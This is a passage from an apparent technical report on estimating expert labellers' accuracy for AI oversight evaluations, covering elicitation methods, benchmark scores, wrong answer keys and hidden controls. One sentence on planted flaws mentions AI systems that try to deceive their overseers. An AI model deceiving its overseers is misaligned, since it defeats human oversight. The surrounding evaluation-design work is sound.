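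The main argument for testing specialists is that most of them are bad at stating how uncertain they are. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report on 33 applications of Cooke's method, in which experts gave ranges for quantities whose true values the analysts could check. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, meaning that the true values fell within their ranges about as often as they had said.

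### From a question to a distribution

The analyst first has to define expert accuracy as something a person could count, for example by asking "Of 100 flawed answers like these, how many would a specialist flag?" This is much clearer than "How accurate are domain experts?", which leaves open which experts, which items and what counts as a correct verdict, especially if the panel can see a sample of the answers and knows how long the specialist has for each one. A second question about 100 sound answers covers specificity.

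The question also has to specify whether it is about one specialist or the average of many. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. Their average sensitivity was 84%, but individuals ranged from 63 to 97%. Their average specificity was 64%, with a range of 34 to 85%. A panel that estimated sensitivity at 80 to 88% would have been right about the average but far off for many individuals. If a single specialist labels all the items, the prior has to cover the spread between individuals.

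Next, each panel member privately gives a few quantiles, which are values that the quantity has a stated chance of falling below. In Cooke's usual format, they give the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. In a four-point format, they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest.

Clarke and Jones, in *Bayesian Estimation for Diagnostic Testing of Biosecurity Risk Material*, used the four-point format to get a prior for a latent class model, which they used to estimate how often flowers, air passengers and cargo containers carried spores of a plant disease into Australia. They asked 13 people, seven of whom had expertise in the disease. Because the participants stated different levels of confidence, the team rescaled every range to 80% confidence. For example, suppose a specialist expects 82 flags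 out of 100, gives a range of 70 to 90, and is 60% confident in it. Multiplying both distances from the best estimate by 80/60 gives a range of 66 to 93. This assumes the stated 60% is accurate, which is a weakness if the specialist is overconfident.

Panel members then usually share their reasons and revise their answers. Someone may know of a study the others have missed, or may have understood "flawed" differently. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), people answer privately, discuss the anonymous results, and answer privately again. The analyst then combines the second answers. In the Sheffield framework (SHELF), a facilitator leads the group, which agrees on the distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. SHELF produces a single distribution with a record of the reasons behind it, but a confident or senior member may influence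 it too much. IDEA reduces that risk by keeping the final answers private.

If the analyst combines the specialists' judgments, the choice of method can change the result considerably. Suppose one specialist gives a 90% range of 0.60 to 0.75 for expert sensitivity and another gives 0.85 to 0.95. Averaging the endpoints gives 0.725 to 0.85, but both specialists consider almost all values in that range unlikely. Averaging the two distributions gives a 90% range of about 0.62 to 0.94, which preserves the disagreement.

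Clarke and Jones averaged the ends of experts' intervals, as many analysts do. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) gives evidence against this. Across 33 studies, a test at the 5% level rejected the statistical accuracy of averaged quantiles in 18 studies and of averaged distributions in only one. The tests typically relied on about ten questions, so they would have missed milder faults, but the contrast is large. It suggests that averaging distributions corrects much of the overconfidence of individual experts.

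### Cooke's classical model

Unlike SHELF and IDEA, Cooke's classical model requires testing the experts. Besides the questions of interest, experts answer seed questions, which come from the same field and have answers that the analyst knows or will learn. For an oversight evaluation, a seed question might be how many of 60 planted errors a group of specialists found in an earlier study.

Each expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's uncertainty is well judged, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest quantile, 45% in each of the two middle bins, and 5% above the highest. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring rule. With N seed questions, a share s of true values in each bin and a stated probability p for that bin, the first step is to calculate

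T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s ÷ p).

The calibration score, C, is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. This is the p-value of a test of whether the expert's stated probabilities are right.

Suppose two experts answer 20 seed questions. The first expert's four bins contain 2, 8, 9 and 1 of the true values, close to the ideal of 1, 9, 9 and 1, which gives a T of 0.89 and a C of 0.83. The second expert's bins contain 4, 6, 6 and 4, so this expert's 90% ranges missed the truth eight times, which gives a T of 12.4 and a C of 0.006.

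An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, I. This score is higher when the expert's distributions are more concentrated relative to a flat distribution over a common background range. The expert's weight is then

weight ∝ C × I if C is at or above a cut-off, and 0 otherwise.

The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. Without a cut-off, the first expert would get about 140 times the weight of the second if both were equally informative. In practice, the second would often fall below the cut-off and get no weight.

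### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Testing the weighted combination on the same questions that set the weights inflates its score. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80% of the seed questions in each of their 33 studies and tested the combination on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights had a higher combined score (C × I) than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The performance-weighted score was typically 1.44 times the equal-weighted score, but the ratio ranged from 0.44 to about 7.5 across studies.

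The improvement came from more informative distributions. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted distributions were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their statistical accuracy was only about 75% as high. That may be a good trade for most uses, but the loss of statistical accuracy matters more in an evaluation with one expert label per item, because the data cannot correct a prior that is too narrow.

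Performance weights seem to help more with the centre of the prior. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared several ways of predicting the true values against a plain average of the experts' medians. The median of an equally weighted combination of distributions improved on that average by 29%, and the median of a performance-weighted combination improved on it by 58%. An evaluator with enough seed questions could reasonably run the analysis with both the equally weighted and the performance-weighted prior.

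Critics have disputed the tests themselves. Robert Clemen, who first asked how the model would perform on new questions, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, a result that is not statistically significant. Two later analyses by Lin and Cheng used the same approach on more studies and reached opposite conclusions.

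Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. For example, suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and their weights depend on how well they predicted past tosses. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have equal weights and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast for tails falls to 32%. The test then scores that forecast against the removed tail. This is a fair criticism of the method, although Cooke is defending his own model, and splits that use 80% of the questions to set the weights leave only two for testing in a study with ten.

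Clemen and others also object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule (one under which experts do best by reporting what they really believe) and that the weights depend heavily on which seed questions the analyst picks. Calleo adds that the score treats the seed questions as independent, though they often share a cause. In his simulations with dependent questions, a test using the standard score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. He estimated that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three real studies held as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

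Seed questions about expert accuracy would probably produce correlated errors, because there are few studies to draw on and several questions would come from each. If the items in one study were unusually hard, a sensible specialist would overestimate all of its results and look badly calibrated because of a single surprise. Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* also describes the method as fairly demanding. For a small evaluation, it may be more realistic to combine the specialists' distributions with equal weights and use a few seed questions to check the result.

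### How well specialists know their own accuracy

Specialists may also overrate their own profession when asked how often its members are right. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers compare doctors' confidence with their results. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* gives the example of a well-calibrated physician who expects 10% of their first diagnoses to be wrong and is wrong 10% of the time.

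Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, showed 50 photographs of skin conditions with biopsy-supported diagnoses to medical students, residents and 24 board-certified dermatologists. Participants chose one of three diagnoses for each photograph and rated their confidence from 33%, the level of a random guess, to 100%. Average confidence exceeded the success rate by 6.3 percentage points for certified dermatologists, 5.5 for residents and 14.8 for students. For the ten melanomas, all participants together were right 62.8% of the time and 69.2% confident. The participants were volunteers working from photographs alone, so the figures may not carry over to clinics, let alone to other fields.

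Experts may be more overconfident on hard items. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* describes earlier work by Meyer and colleagues in which doctors' overconfidence grew as cases got harder. It also cites a review by Fischhoff, which found that warnings, rewards and clear instructions did little to reduce overconfidence. Telling a panel to allow for its own overconfidence is therefore unlikely to be enough, and the analyst will have to correct for it.

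Experts' confidence still gives some indication of which of their answers are correct. Among the certified dermatologists, confidence was moderately higher for correct diagnoses than for incorrect ones. AHRQ PSNet's *Are pathologists self-aware of their diagnostic accuracy?* (2022) summarises a finding from Clayton, Eguchi and Kerr (2023) that pathologists whose confidence tracked their accuracy better were more likely to request a second opinion when their diagnosis was wrong than when it was right. An evaluator could use experts' confidence to choose which labels to have checked, even if their average confidence is too high to serve as a prior.

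These doctors were rating their own answers, whereas a panel member has to estimate how accurate other specialists are. The errors in these two kinds of estimate could easily differ, because people might be less generous to colleagues than to themselves, or might picture the best people in their field when asked about "a specialist". An evaluator can measure both errors by having panel members label some items with known answers, then predict their own score and the average score of the others. The relevant error for the prior is the gap between the predicted and actual group average.

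### Correcting the centre and the width

Overconfidence can make the prior's centre too high, if specialists overrate the accuracy of specialists, and its range too narrow, if they also overrate how well they know that accuracy. Seed questions can help to separate the two. If the true values fall mostly below the stated ranges, the centre is probably too high, and if they fall outside on both sides, the ranges are probably too narrow.

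Suppose a panel estimates that an expert would judge 90 of 100 answers correctly, with a 90% range of 85 to 95. In the running example, this implies an overseer accuracy of 0.85, with a range of 0.81 to 0.90, if the overseer and the expert err independently.

The same panel has answered 20 seed questions about specialists' scores in past tests. On average, the true score was 6 points below the panel's best estimate, so the analyst lowers the centre by 6 points, to 0.84. The analyst also lowers all 20 seed ranges by 6 points and recounts how many contain the true score. If 12 do, the panel's "90%" ranges are really 60% ranges. With roughly bell-shaped errors, a 60% range extends 0.84 standard deviations on either side of the centre and a 90% range extends 1.64, so the ranges need to be about twice as wide. The corrected range is 0.74 to 0.94.

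| | Panel's answer | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Expert accuracy (90% range) | 0.90 (0.85–0.95) | 0.84 (0.74–0.94) |
| Beta prior (α, β) | 86.8, 9.6 | 29.7, 5.7 |
| Equivalent sample size | 96 | 35 |
| Overseer accuracy implied by centre | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Overseer accuracy implied by range | 0.81–0.90 | 0.82–1.00 |

About a sixth of the corrected prior's probability lies below 0.78, the lowest expert accuracy consistent with the data under independence, so the last range ends at 1.00.

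The correction reverses the main finding. The overseer is less accurate than the expert on the panel's own figures (0.85 against 0.90) but more accurate after the correction (0.91 against 0.84). Lowering the expert's accuracy by more than 2.6 percentage points, to below the earlier threshold of 0.874, reverses the order. A panel that overestimates its profession's accuracy therefore makes AI-assisted overseers look less accurate than they are, at least when the overseers' errors are independent of the experts'.

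Twenty seed questions give only a rough estimate of either correction. If the true coverage of the shifted ranges were 75% instead of 60%, they would need to be only about 1.4 times as wide. The 6-point shift also assumes that the panel overrates specialists as much on the new items as it did on the old ones. The evidence on difficult cases suggests the shift might need to be larger for hard items.

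### Asking a language model instead

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so several teams have tried to get priors from language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) runs a structured elicitation with AI agents in place of experts. It reports accurate and calibrated estimates across three benchmarks and three reproduced expert studies.

Other tests have found severe overconfidence. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for 400 population statistics such as rates of disease. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, but longer reasoning gave no consistent benefit. Newer models may have improved. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler and Hellton, 2025) found that the moderately informative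 priors suggested by three models were often too confident.

Asking more models, or the same model many times, doesn't produce independent opinions. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked models to predict how strongly various features affect an outcome such as a house price. Errors were correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings of the question and models from two companies. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single one. An analyst who treated those answers as 20 independent opinions would get a very narrow prior centered on a shared mistake.

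Whether a model contributes new evidence depends on where its answer comes from. Zou and Liu found that the priors became uninformative when they hid the names of the features, so the models were using what they associated with those names. The models were not necessarily just recalling data, because the priors also helped with house sales that took place after the models' training. On three problems built from physical and economic formulas, a model also got the direction of every real effect right, but it got the sizes wrong. Knowing the direction doesn't help with expert accuracy, because the analyst needs to know whether the figure is closer to 0.80 or 0.95.

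A model's estimate of expert accuracy is probably an unsourced summary of published studies. It could lead an evaluator to studies worth reading, but combining it with a prior based on those same studies would count them twice. Agreement with a human panel only weakly supports the estimate, since the panel and the model may have learned from the same literature. Sometimes a model is used only to translate a person's stated beliefs into a prior. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a model gave a user who was "quite confident" a beta prior with α = 5 and β = 5, which carries the weight of ten observations, but the model had to invent that weight.

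Compared with the best standard method, Zou and Liu's model-based priors clearly improved predictions on six of 18 outside problems and clearly harmed them on four. Zou and Liu reduced the harm by using the data to set how much weight the prior received. An evaluator with one expert label per item can't do this, because those labels can barely correct the prior.

Hobor and colleagues instead widened the models' ranges until they covered the known answers to a separate set of questions at the intended rate. This brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. For expert accuracy, the known answers would have to be specialists' measured scores on comparable tasks, and an evaluator with a few dozen such scores could base the prior on them directly.

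## Priors from experts' scores on questions with known answers

Researchers have often measured how well experts do on questions with known answers. An evaluator who has such scores can use the counts of right and wrong verdicts as the α and β of a beta prior, instead of asking a panel to guess how accurate experts are. Some analysts add 1 to each count, which is equivalent to starting with a flat prior. Verdicts on answers known to be flawed give the prior for expert sensitivity, and verdicts on answers known to be sound give the prior for specificity.

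Scoring experts on questions with known answers avoids the main faults of expert panels. Nobody has to rate their own profession, the width of the prior depends on the number of questions rather than on anyone's confidence, and a sceptic can repeat the test. Cooke's method already uses such scores to decide which experts to trust.

However, a score measures accuracy on particular questions asked in a particular way. Most published tests ask people to pick an answer from a list, whereas an expert in an oversight evaluation has to decide whether an AI's answer is flawed. Test designers also choose questions deliberately, and sometimes they record the wrong answer as the correct one.

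### The GPQA scores

GPQA is a set of 448 difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options. According to LabIndex, an online index of AI benchmarks, experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled non-experts who could search the web freely got 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The experts' score rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect.

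An accuracy of 65% on 448 questions, taken at face value, means 291 right answers and 157 wrong ones. A beta prior with those counts as its parameters puts 95% of its weight between about 0.61 and 0.69. That is much narrower than most panels would choose, but it is a prior for how often experts pick the right option out of four, whereas an oversight evaluation needs their sensitivity and specificity.

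### Converting a multiple-choice score

Suppose an AI proposes one of the four options. The expert works out their own answer first, accepts the AI's answer if the two match, and flags it otherwise. Let a be the expert's multiple-choice accuracy.

If the AI's answer is correct, the expert accepts it only when they also found the correct option. Specificity therefore equals a, which is 0.65 for the GPQA experts.

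If the AI's answer is wrong, the expert accepts it only when they made the same mistake. Let w be the share of the expert's errors that land on the option the AI proposed. Then

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − a) × w.

If expert errors spread evenly over the three wrong options, w is one third and sensitivity is 1 − 0.35 ÷ 3, or 0.88. But wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If 70% of expert errors fall on the option the AI proposed, sensitivity drops to 0.76.

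| Who answers | Multiple-choice accuracy | Share of errors on the AI's option | Specificity | Sensitivity | Overall accuracy if a quarter of AI answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.65 | one third | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Experts | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Experts, recognised mistakes discounted | 0.74 | one third | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Experts, recognised mistakes discounted | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
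| Non-experts | 0.34 | one third | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Random guessers | 0.25 | one third | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

The high sensitivities are less impressive than they look, because someone who guesses at random would flag 75% of wrong answers. A random guess differs from the AI's answer 75% of the time whether or not the AI is correct, so the guesser would also flag 75% of correct answers.

The score gives no information about w, so the evaluator needs to know which wrong options the experts chose. Assuming that their errors are spread evenly across the wrong options is probably too optimistic. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) audited multiple-choice benchmarks and found that earlier attempts to repair them had added implausible wrong options and questions with several correct answers. If one or two of the wrong options are implausible, experts' errors will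 be concentrated on the others. An AI that answers wrongly will also tend to choose a plausible option, likely one that tempts experts too.

Experts who judged this way would also flag many answers. With a quarter of the AI's answers wrong and errors evenly spread, experts with a GPQA score of 65% would flag about 193 answers out of 400. The experts in the running example flagged 130. A specificity of 0.65 could produce so few flags only if hardly any answers were flawed. In that case, the two judges' flags would coincide by chance on about 39 answers, but they coincided on 81. The data can therefore reject this prior. The experts in the example must have been working on easier items than GPQA's or judging them differently.

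### When experts can see the AI's answer

Experts in an oversight evaluation usually read the AI's answer before they reach a verdict, and this can greatly change their errors. The best evidence comes from *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), in which experts assessed AI solutions of known correctness. One of its datasets contains 319 medical exam questions, selected so that a version of GPT-4 got 80% wrong according to the answer key. Two clinicians answered each question with GPT-4's long written answer in front of them. They could search online and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question.

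The published percentages set a lower limit on w. One clinician, who answered all 319 questions, chose the same option as GPT-4 about 201 times. GPT-4 was right on 64 questions, so at least 137 of those shared choices were wrong. The clinician missed the keyed answer about 153 times, so at least 90% of the misses matched GPT-4's option. For the nine clinicians who shared the role of second reader, the same calculation gives at least 73%. If the misses were spread evenly over the four wrong options, the figure would be 25%. Some of the misses may be errors in the answer key.

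The conversion formula gives the first clinician a sensitivity of 0.57 when w is 0.90 and accuracy is 0.52. An even spread would have given 0.88.

Recchia and colleagues also scored experts directly on judging whether solutions were flawed or correct, which makes the conversion unnecessary. They treat "correct" as the positive result, so their specificity is what this report calls sensitivity.

| What the experts judged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flawed items | Sound items |
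|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers to the medical exam questions | 0.44 | 0.92 | 160 | 62 |
| Competition computer programs | 0.98 | 0.99 | 317 | 316 |
| Sentences in AI-written legal arguments | 0.82 | 0.96 | 196 | 223 |
| Sentences in arguments about Lojban, a constructed language | 0.87 | 0.99 | 98 | 83 |
| Sentences in arguments about surgery (majority of three clinicians) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 39 | 129 |

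In every row, the experts were better at accepting sound items than at catching flawed ones. The conversion from GPQA predicts the opposite, because it assumes an expert flags everything that differs from their own answer. An expert who reads a fluent argument for a wrong answer may well accept it despite having doubts.

The medical figures are the most relevant to oversight, since the clinicians were judging natural errors in difficult AI answers. They are based on 222 of the 319 questions. Recchia and colleagues excluded the 97 on which neither clinician had chosen the keyed answer, because the key might have been wrong or the clinicians might have been following British practice in an American exam. This removed 95 of the 255 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, but only 2 of the 64 it had got right. If the key was correct on most of the excluded questions, the clinicians' true sensitivity on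 the full set was probably even lower than 0.44.

The figures for law, Lojban and surgery probably err the other way, overstating experts' accuracy. The "known" answer for each of those sentences is a verdict that earlier expert reviewers agreed on, and the scores exclude sentences they disagreed on. The known answers for the programs are the most reliable, because each buggy program had failed a test.

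The clinician flagged 71 of 160 wrong answers and accepted 57 of 62 correct ones, which gives beta priors of (71, 89) for sensitivity and (57, 5) for specificity. If the two judges in the running example err independently, the sensitivity and specificity from the legal arguments would imply that 37% of the answers were flawed and that the overseer's accuracy was 0.82. The medical figures don't fit the example under that assumption. The choice between two datasets from the same paper therefore matters more than the sampling error in either. The evaluator should at least start from scores on similar items, though how far to discount those scores is a separate question.

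### How the choice of questions moves the score

GPQA is best known for its Diamond subset of 198 questions, selected because both expert checkers answered them correctly and most non-experts did not. LabIndex gives an expert accuracy of 81.3% on Diamond and 65% on the full set. The selection must have allowed some exceptions, since expert accuracy would otherwise be 100%, but choosing questions that experts answered correctly still inflates the figure.

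Replacing the experts would not fully remove this bias. Suppose any given expert has a 90% chance of correctly answering each question in the easier half of a set and a 40% chance in the harder half, for an average accuracy of 65%. Two experts will both answer correctly on 81% of the easier questions and 16% of the harder ones, so easier questions make up about 84% of the selected subset. The original two experts have a perfect score on this subset, and a new expert would score about 82%. That score is a fair measure of accuracy on the subset, but it overstates accuracy on the full set by 17 points.

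The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA*, a page about its own version of the test, gives an expert baseline of 69.7% on Diamond and credits the original paper. This is hard to reconcile with 81.3%. If the lower figure came from experts who had no part in selecting the questions, it would better predict how a new expert would do, but an evaluator should find out where it came from before using it.

Discounting mistakes that the experts later recognised also raises the estimate, from 65% to 74% on the full set. The higher figure is wrong for a prior on expert labels, because experts who label AI answers make the same mistakes and are not shown the correct solution afterwards. It would suit an evaluation only if the experts had a comparable chance to notice and correct their mistakes, though it may be a reasonable measure of what experts know.

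The discount is also one-sided, because it is based on a review of wrong answers only and doesn't correct for lucky guesses. If the experts either knew the answer or guessed at random among the four options, a score of 65% means that they knew 53% of the answers and guessed another 12% correctly. This matters when the evaluation uses free-form answers, because an expert assessing one can't pick the right answer from a list by luck or by elimination.

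The difficulty of the questions has the opposite effect. GPQA consists of questions meant to defeat skilled people with web access, and Recchia and colleagues chose medical questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong. The clinicians matched the key on only 51 to 59% of those medical questions. Qualified doctors would surely do better on ordinary medical questions, so a prior taken from either set is likely to be too low for ordinary items. Such a prior would also make the overseer look better than it is, so an evaluator hoping for a good result should be especially careful about taking expert accuracy from a test designed to be hard.

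### Wrong answer keys

All of these scores assume that the answer key is right. When it is wrong, an expert who finds the true answer loses a mark, and one who makes the same mistake as the key gains one. Let k be the share of questions with a wrong key. Among those questions, let h be the share that the expert truly gets right and s the share on which the expert picks the same wrong answer as the key. Then

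measured score = true accuracy − k × (h − s).

Wrong keys therefore lower the score as long as experts, on the questions with wrong keys, choose the true answer more often than the keyed one. Suppose 8% of the keys are wrong, and on those questions experts choose the true answer 70% of the time and the keyed answer 10% of the time. Experts with a true accuracy of 70% would then score 65%.

Even keys that experts have vetted can have a high error rate, as several recent audits found.

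| Question set | Faults found | Which questions the auditors examined |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 147 of 350 (42%) | The whole set |
| SWE-bench Verified | 82 of 138 (59%) | Tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently |
| A high-school statistics exam | 2 of 25 (8%) | Questions that at most one of 15 AI models got right |
| GPQA Diamond | 7 of 198 (4%) | The whole subset |

FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Human reviewers then checked the problems, and in June Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) listed 135 as corrected and 12 as removed. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's blog post, says that the correction raised all the AI models'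 scores, as would be expected if correct answers had been marked wrong.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks whose answer key is a set of automatic tests. In OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test so strict that it rejected working programs. The engineers reviewed only tasks that a strong model had failed at least some of the time, so 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole set. The 82 faulty tasks they found put that rate at no less than 16%.

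McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a less laborious method on three multiple-choice statistics exams. They reviewed every question on which at most one of 15 AI models had chosen the keyed answer, and found two wrong keys among the 25 questions of one established exam and none in the other two. This method misses any wrong key that two or more models agree with, so its count of wrong keys is also a minimum.

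The low figure for GPQA Diamond comes from Recchia and colleagues, whose reviewers disagreed with the question writers on seven questions. LabIndex cites an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% may be invalid. Either way, the rate is probably higher in the full set, because a question with a wrong key could normally enter Diamond only if both experts chose the same wrong answer as the key. Those that did enter raise the experts' score on Diamond, because h is close to 0 and s is close to 1 for these questions.

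Selecting questions that AI models fail has the opposite effect, and it can leave a test with many wrong answer keys. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection whose labels people have rechecked. Overall, 11.1% of the images were mislabelled, but the figure was 61% among the 1,892 images on which all 66 classifiers were marked wrong. This group included about a fifth of all mislabelled images and fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones, because a classifier that recognises the object in a mislabelled image is always marked wrong.

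Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions, went through a similar filter: its organisers rejected questions that leading AI models could answer. Guo measured the effect on images, and its size could be quite different for written questions. But the mechanism is the same, so an evaluator should expect an unusually high share of wrong answer keys in any set filtered this way. The evaluator should therefore not take a low expert score on such a set as a sign of poor experts.

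If a sample of the answer keys has been audited, the evaluator can correct the experts' score with the formula above. Otherwise, the prior should include a plausible range for k. For a score of 65% and the same pattern of expert answers on the faulty questions, raising k from 0 to 0.2 moves the centre of the prior from 0.65 to 0.77. The evaluator should also check whether the scores predate a correction to the answer key. For example, experts who took FrontierMath before June 2026 would have been marked against the old key.

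### Hiding known answers among the study's own items

An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by testing the experts during the study. The evaluator mixes known-truth controls, which are answers already known to be correct or incorrect, into the items the experts are labelling, without telling them which items are controls. The resulting score then applies to the study's own experts, task and instructions.

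Guo did this when estimating how many labels were wrong in two image benchmarks. One volunteer judged 450 items, of which 400 came from the benchmarks and 20 were repeats. The other 30 were controls from ImageNet, 15 with a correct label and 15 with a wrong one. The volunteer gave a verdict on 29 of the controls, flagging 10 of 14 wrong labels and none of the 15 correct ones, for a sensitivity of 0.71 and a specificity of 1.

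For one of the benchmarks, ImageNet-Hard, the volunteer called 41% of the labels wrong (among the images they felt able to decide, and leaving aside those taken from ImageNet). Since the volunteer evidently missed some wrong labels, Guo applied the same correction that gave the prevalence of *Strongyloides* from serology:

(0.41 + 1 − 1) ÷ (0.71 + 1 − 1) = 0.57.

The 95% interval widened from 33–48% to 40–90%. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, because the narrow one was calculated as if the volunteer were infallible.

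The interval may still be a little too narrow. The volunteer got all 15 verdicts right, but their true specificity could easily be 0.90, which would lower the estimate from 57% to about 50%. Guo's bootstrap misses this uncertainty because it resamples the observed results, and a sample drawn from 15 correct verdicts never contains an error. A beta prior with α = 16 and β = 1 would have represented that uncertainty, since its 95% interval runs from about 0.79 to 1.

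The volunteer decided 12 of the 20 repeated items both times and gave the same answer each time, but missed 29% of the wrong labels among the controls. Even perfect consistency on repeated items therefore doesn't show that an expert is accurate.

Controls also solve the counting problem in a study with one expert label per item. The study's own verdicts supply three free numbers for five unknowns. The controls add two more free numbers: the share of flawed controls that the expert flags and the share of sound controls that the expert accepts. Under conditional independence, this gives five free numbers for five unknowns, so more data can now narrow the answer.

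It takes a fair number of controls to narrow the prior much. Suppose the expert in the running example judges 85% of controls correctly, with equal accuracy on flawed and sound ones.

| Controls | Expert accuracy (95% range) | Overseer accuracy implied by that range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.77–0.91 | 0.84–1.00 |
| 400 | 0.81–0.88 | 0.87–0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.88–0.93 |

100 controls are too few to establish whether the overseer is more accurate than the expert, because the range for expert accuracy includes the threshold of 0.874. Even 400 controls, as many as there are items in the study, are not quite enough. A small study will therefore usually have to combine its controls with a prior from another source, which is easy because the counts add to the prior's α and β.

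### What makes a good control

The evaluator must know the truth about each control, so controls tend to be clear-cut cases. Guo took controls only from images on which two earlier relabelling projects agreed, which excluded the 14% of ImageNet's images on which they disagreed. The volunteer marked 1 of 30 controls as unclear but 117 of the 400 benchmark images, which suggests that the controls were easier. An expert's score on easy controls will overstate the expert's accuracy on the study's items, which makes the overseer look worse than they are. An evaluator can easily detect this by comparing the share of "unclear" verdicts, or the time that experts spend, between the controls and the study's items.

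Planting flaws in sound answers is another way to get controls, since whoever plants a flaw knows it is there, but both the original answers and the planted flaws need careful checking. When Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 corrupt worked solutions to 187 problems in mathematics, science and finance, they kept only 95 after manual review, because some of the originals contained mistakes or were too terse to verify, and some of the planted errors were unconvincing. In four of the remaining 95, the corrupted solution still reached the correct final answer. An expert who accepted one of those could be right about the answer and wrong about the reasoning, so researchers have to define which one experts are judging.

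Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. For GPQA Diamond, Recchia and colleagues asked specialists to make the errors subtle enough to deceive people with limited training, and the specialists revised 165 of 198 AI-written drafts. An expert would probably score higher on careless everyday errors than on flaws like these, but the score on these flaws could be about right for evaluating oversight of AI systems that try to deceive their overseers.

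The experts should also be told the same things about the controls as about the other questions. After the first 149 medical questions, Recchia and colleagues told their clinicians that the model got only about 20% of such questions right. The clinician who answered every question then chose the model's answer less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and matched the key more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians hardly changed. Practice could explain part of the improvement, but it would be unwise to apply the accuracy of experts who expect many flaws to experts who expect few. For the same reason, the share of flawed answers among the controls should be close to the share expected in the study, even though this leaves fewer flawed controls for estimating sensitivity.

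If the overseers also label the controls, the evaluator can see directly how often both judges make the same mistake. The flawed controls, the sound controls and the study's own items then each supply three free numbers, nine in total. That is enough to estimate the seven unknowns of the model that doesn't assume conditional independence, provided that both judges err on the controls in the same way as on the study's own items.

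## Priors from agreement between experts

Many datasets have no answers of known correctness but report how often two experts gave the same verdict. This agreement rate is often the only published evidence of how reliable the labels are. It requires no answer key or panel, and it can be measured on the evaluation's own items, so there is no need to argue that exam scores carry over to those items.

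Agreement between experts can inform a prior on their accuracy because experts who err independently can agree often only if they are accurate. Two experts who are each right on 70% of answers, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on 58% of them. At 90% accuracy, they will agree on 82%. An analyst who sees 80% agreement can therefore infer an accuracy of about 89%. The weak point of this method is its assumption that the experts' mistakes are unrelated.

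### The formula for two experts

Suppose two equally accurate experts label the same answers as flawed or sound. As before, e is each expert's accuracy, but A is now the rate at which the two experts agree. The shared-error rate p is the fraction of one expert's errors that the other repeats, which may differ from the fraction that an overseer repeats.

The experts disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The first is wrong and the second right on (1 − e)(1 − p) of the items, and the reverse happens equally often. So 1 − A = 2(1 − e)(1 − p), which gives

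error rate = (1 − A) ÷ (2(1 − p)).

If the mistakes are unrelated, and the experts err equally often on flawed and sound answers, p equals the error rate and the equation becomes

e = (1 + √(2A − 1)) ÷ 2.

If two equally accurate experts agree on 80% of binary questions and make mistakes independently, each has an accuracy of 0.89. If each expert repeats half of the other's mistakes, their accuracy is 0.80, the same as the agreement rate. If each repeats 70%, their accuracy is only 0.67. The highest possible accuracy is 0.90, when the experts never make the same mistake.

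### A ceiling without a floor

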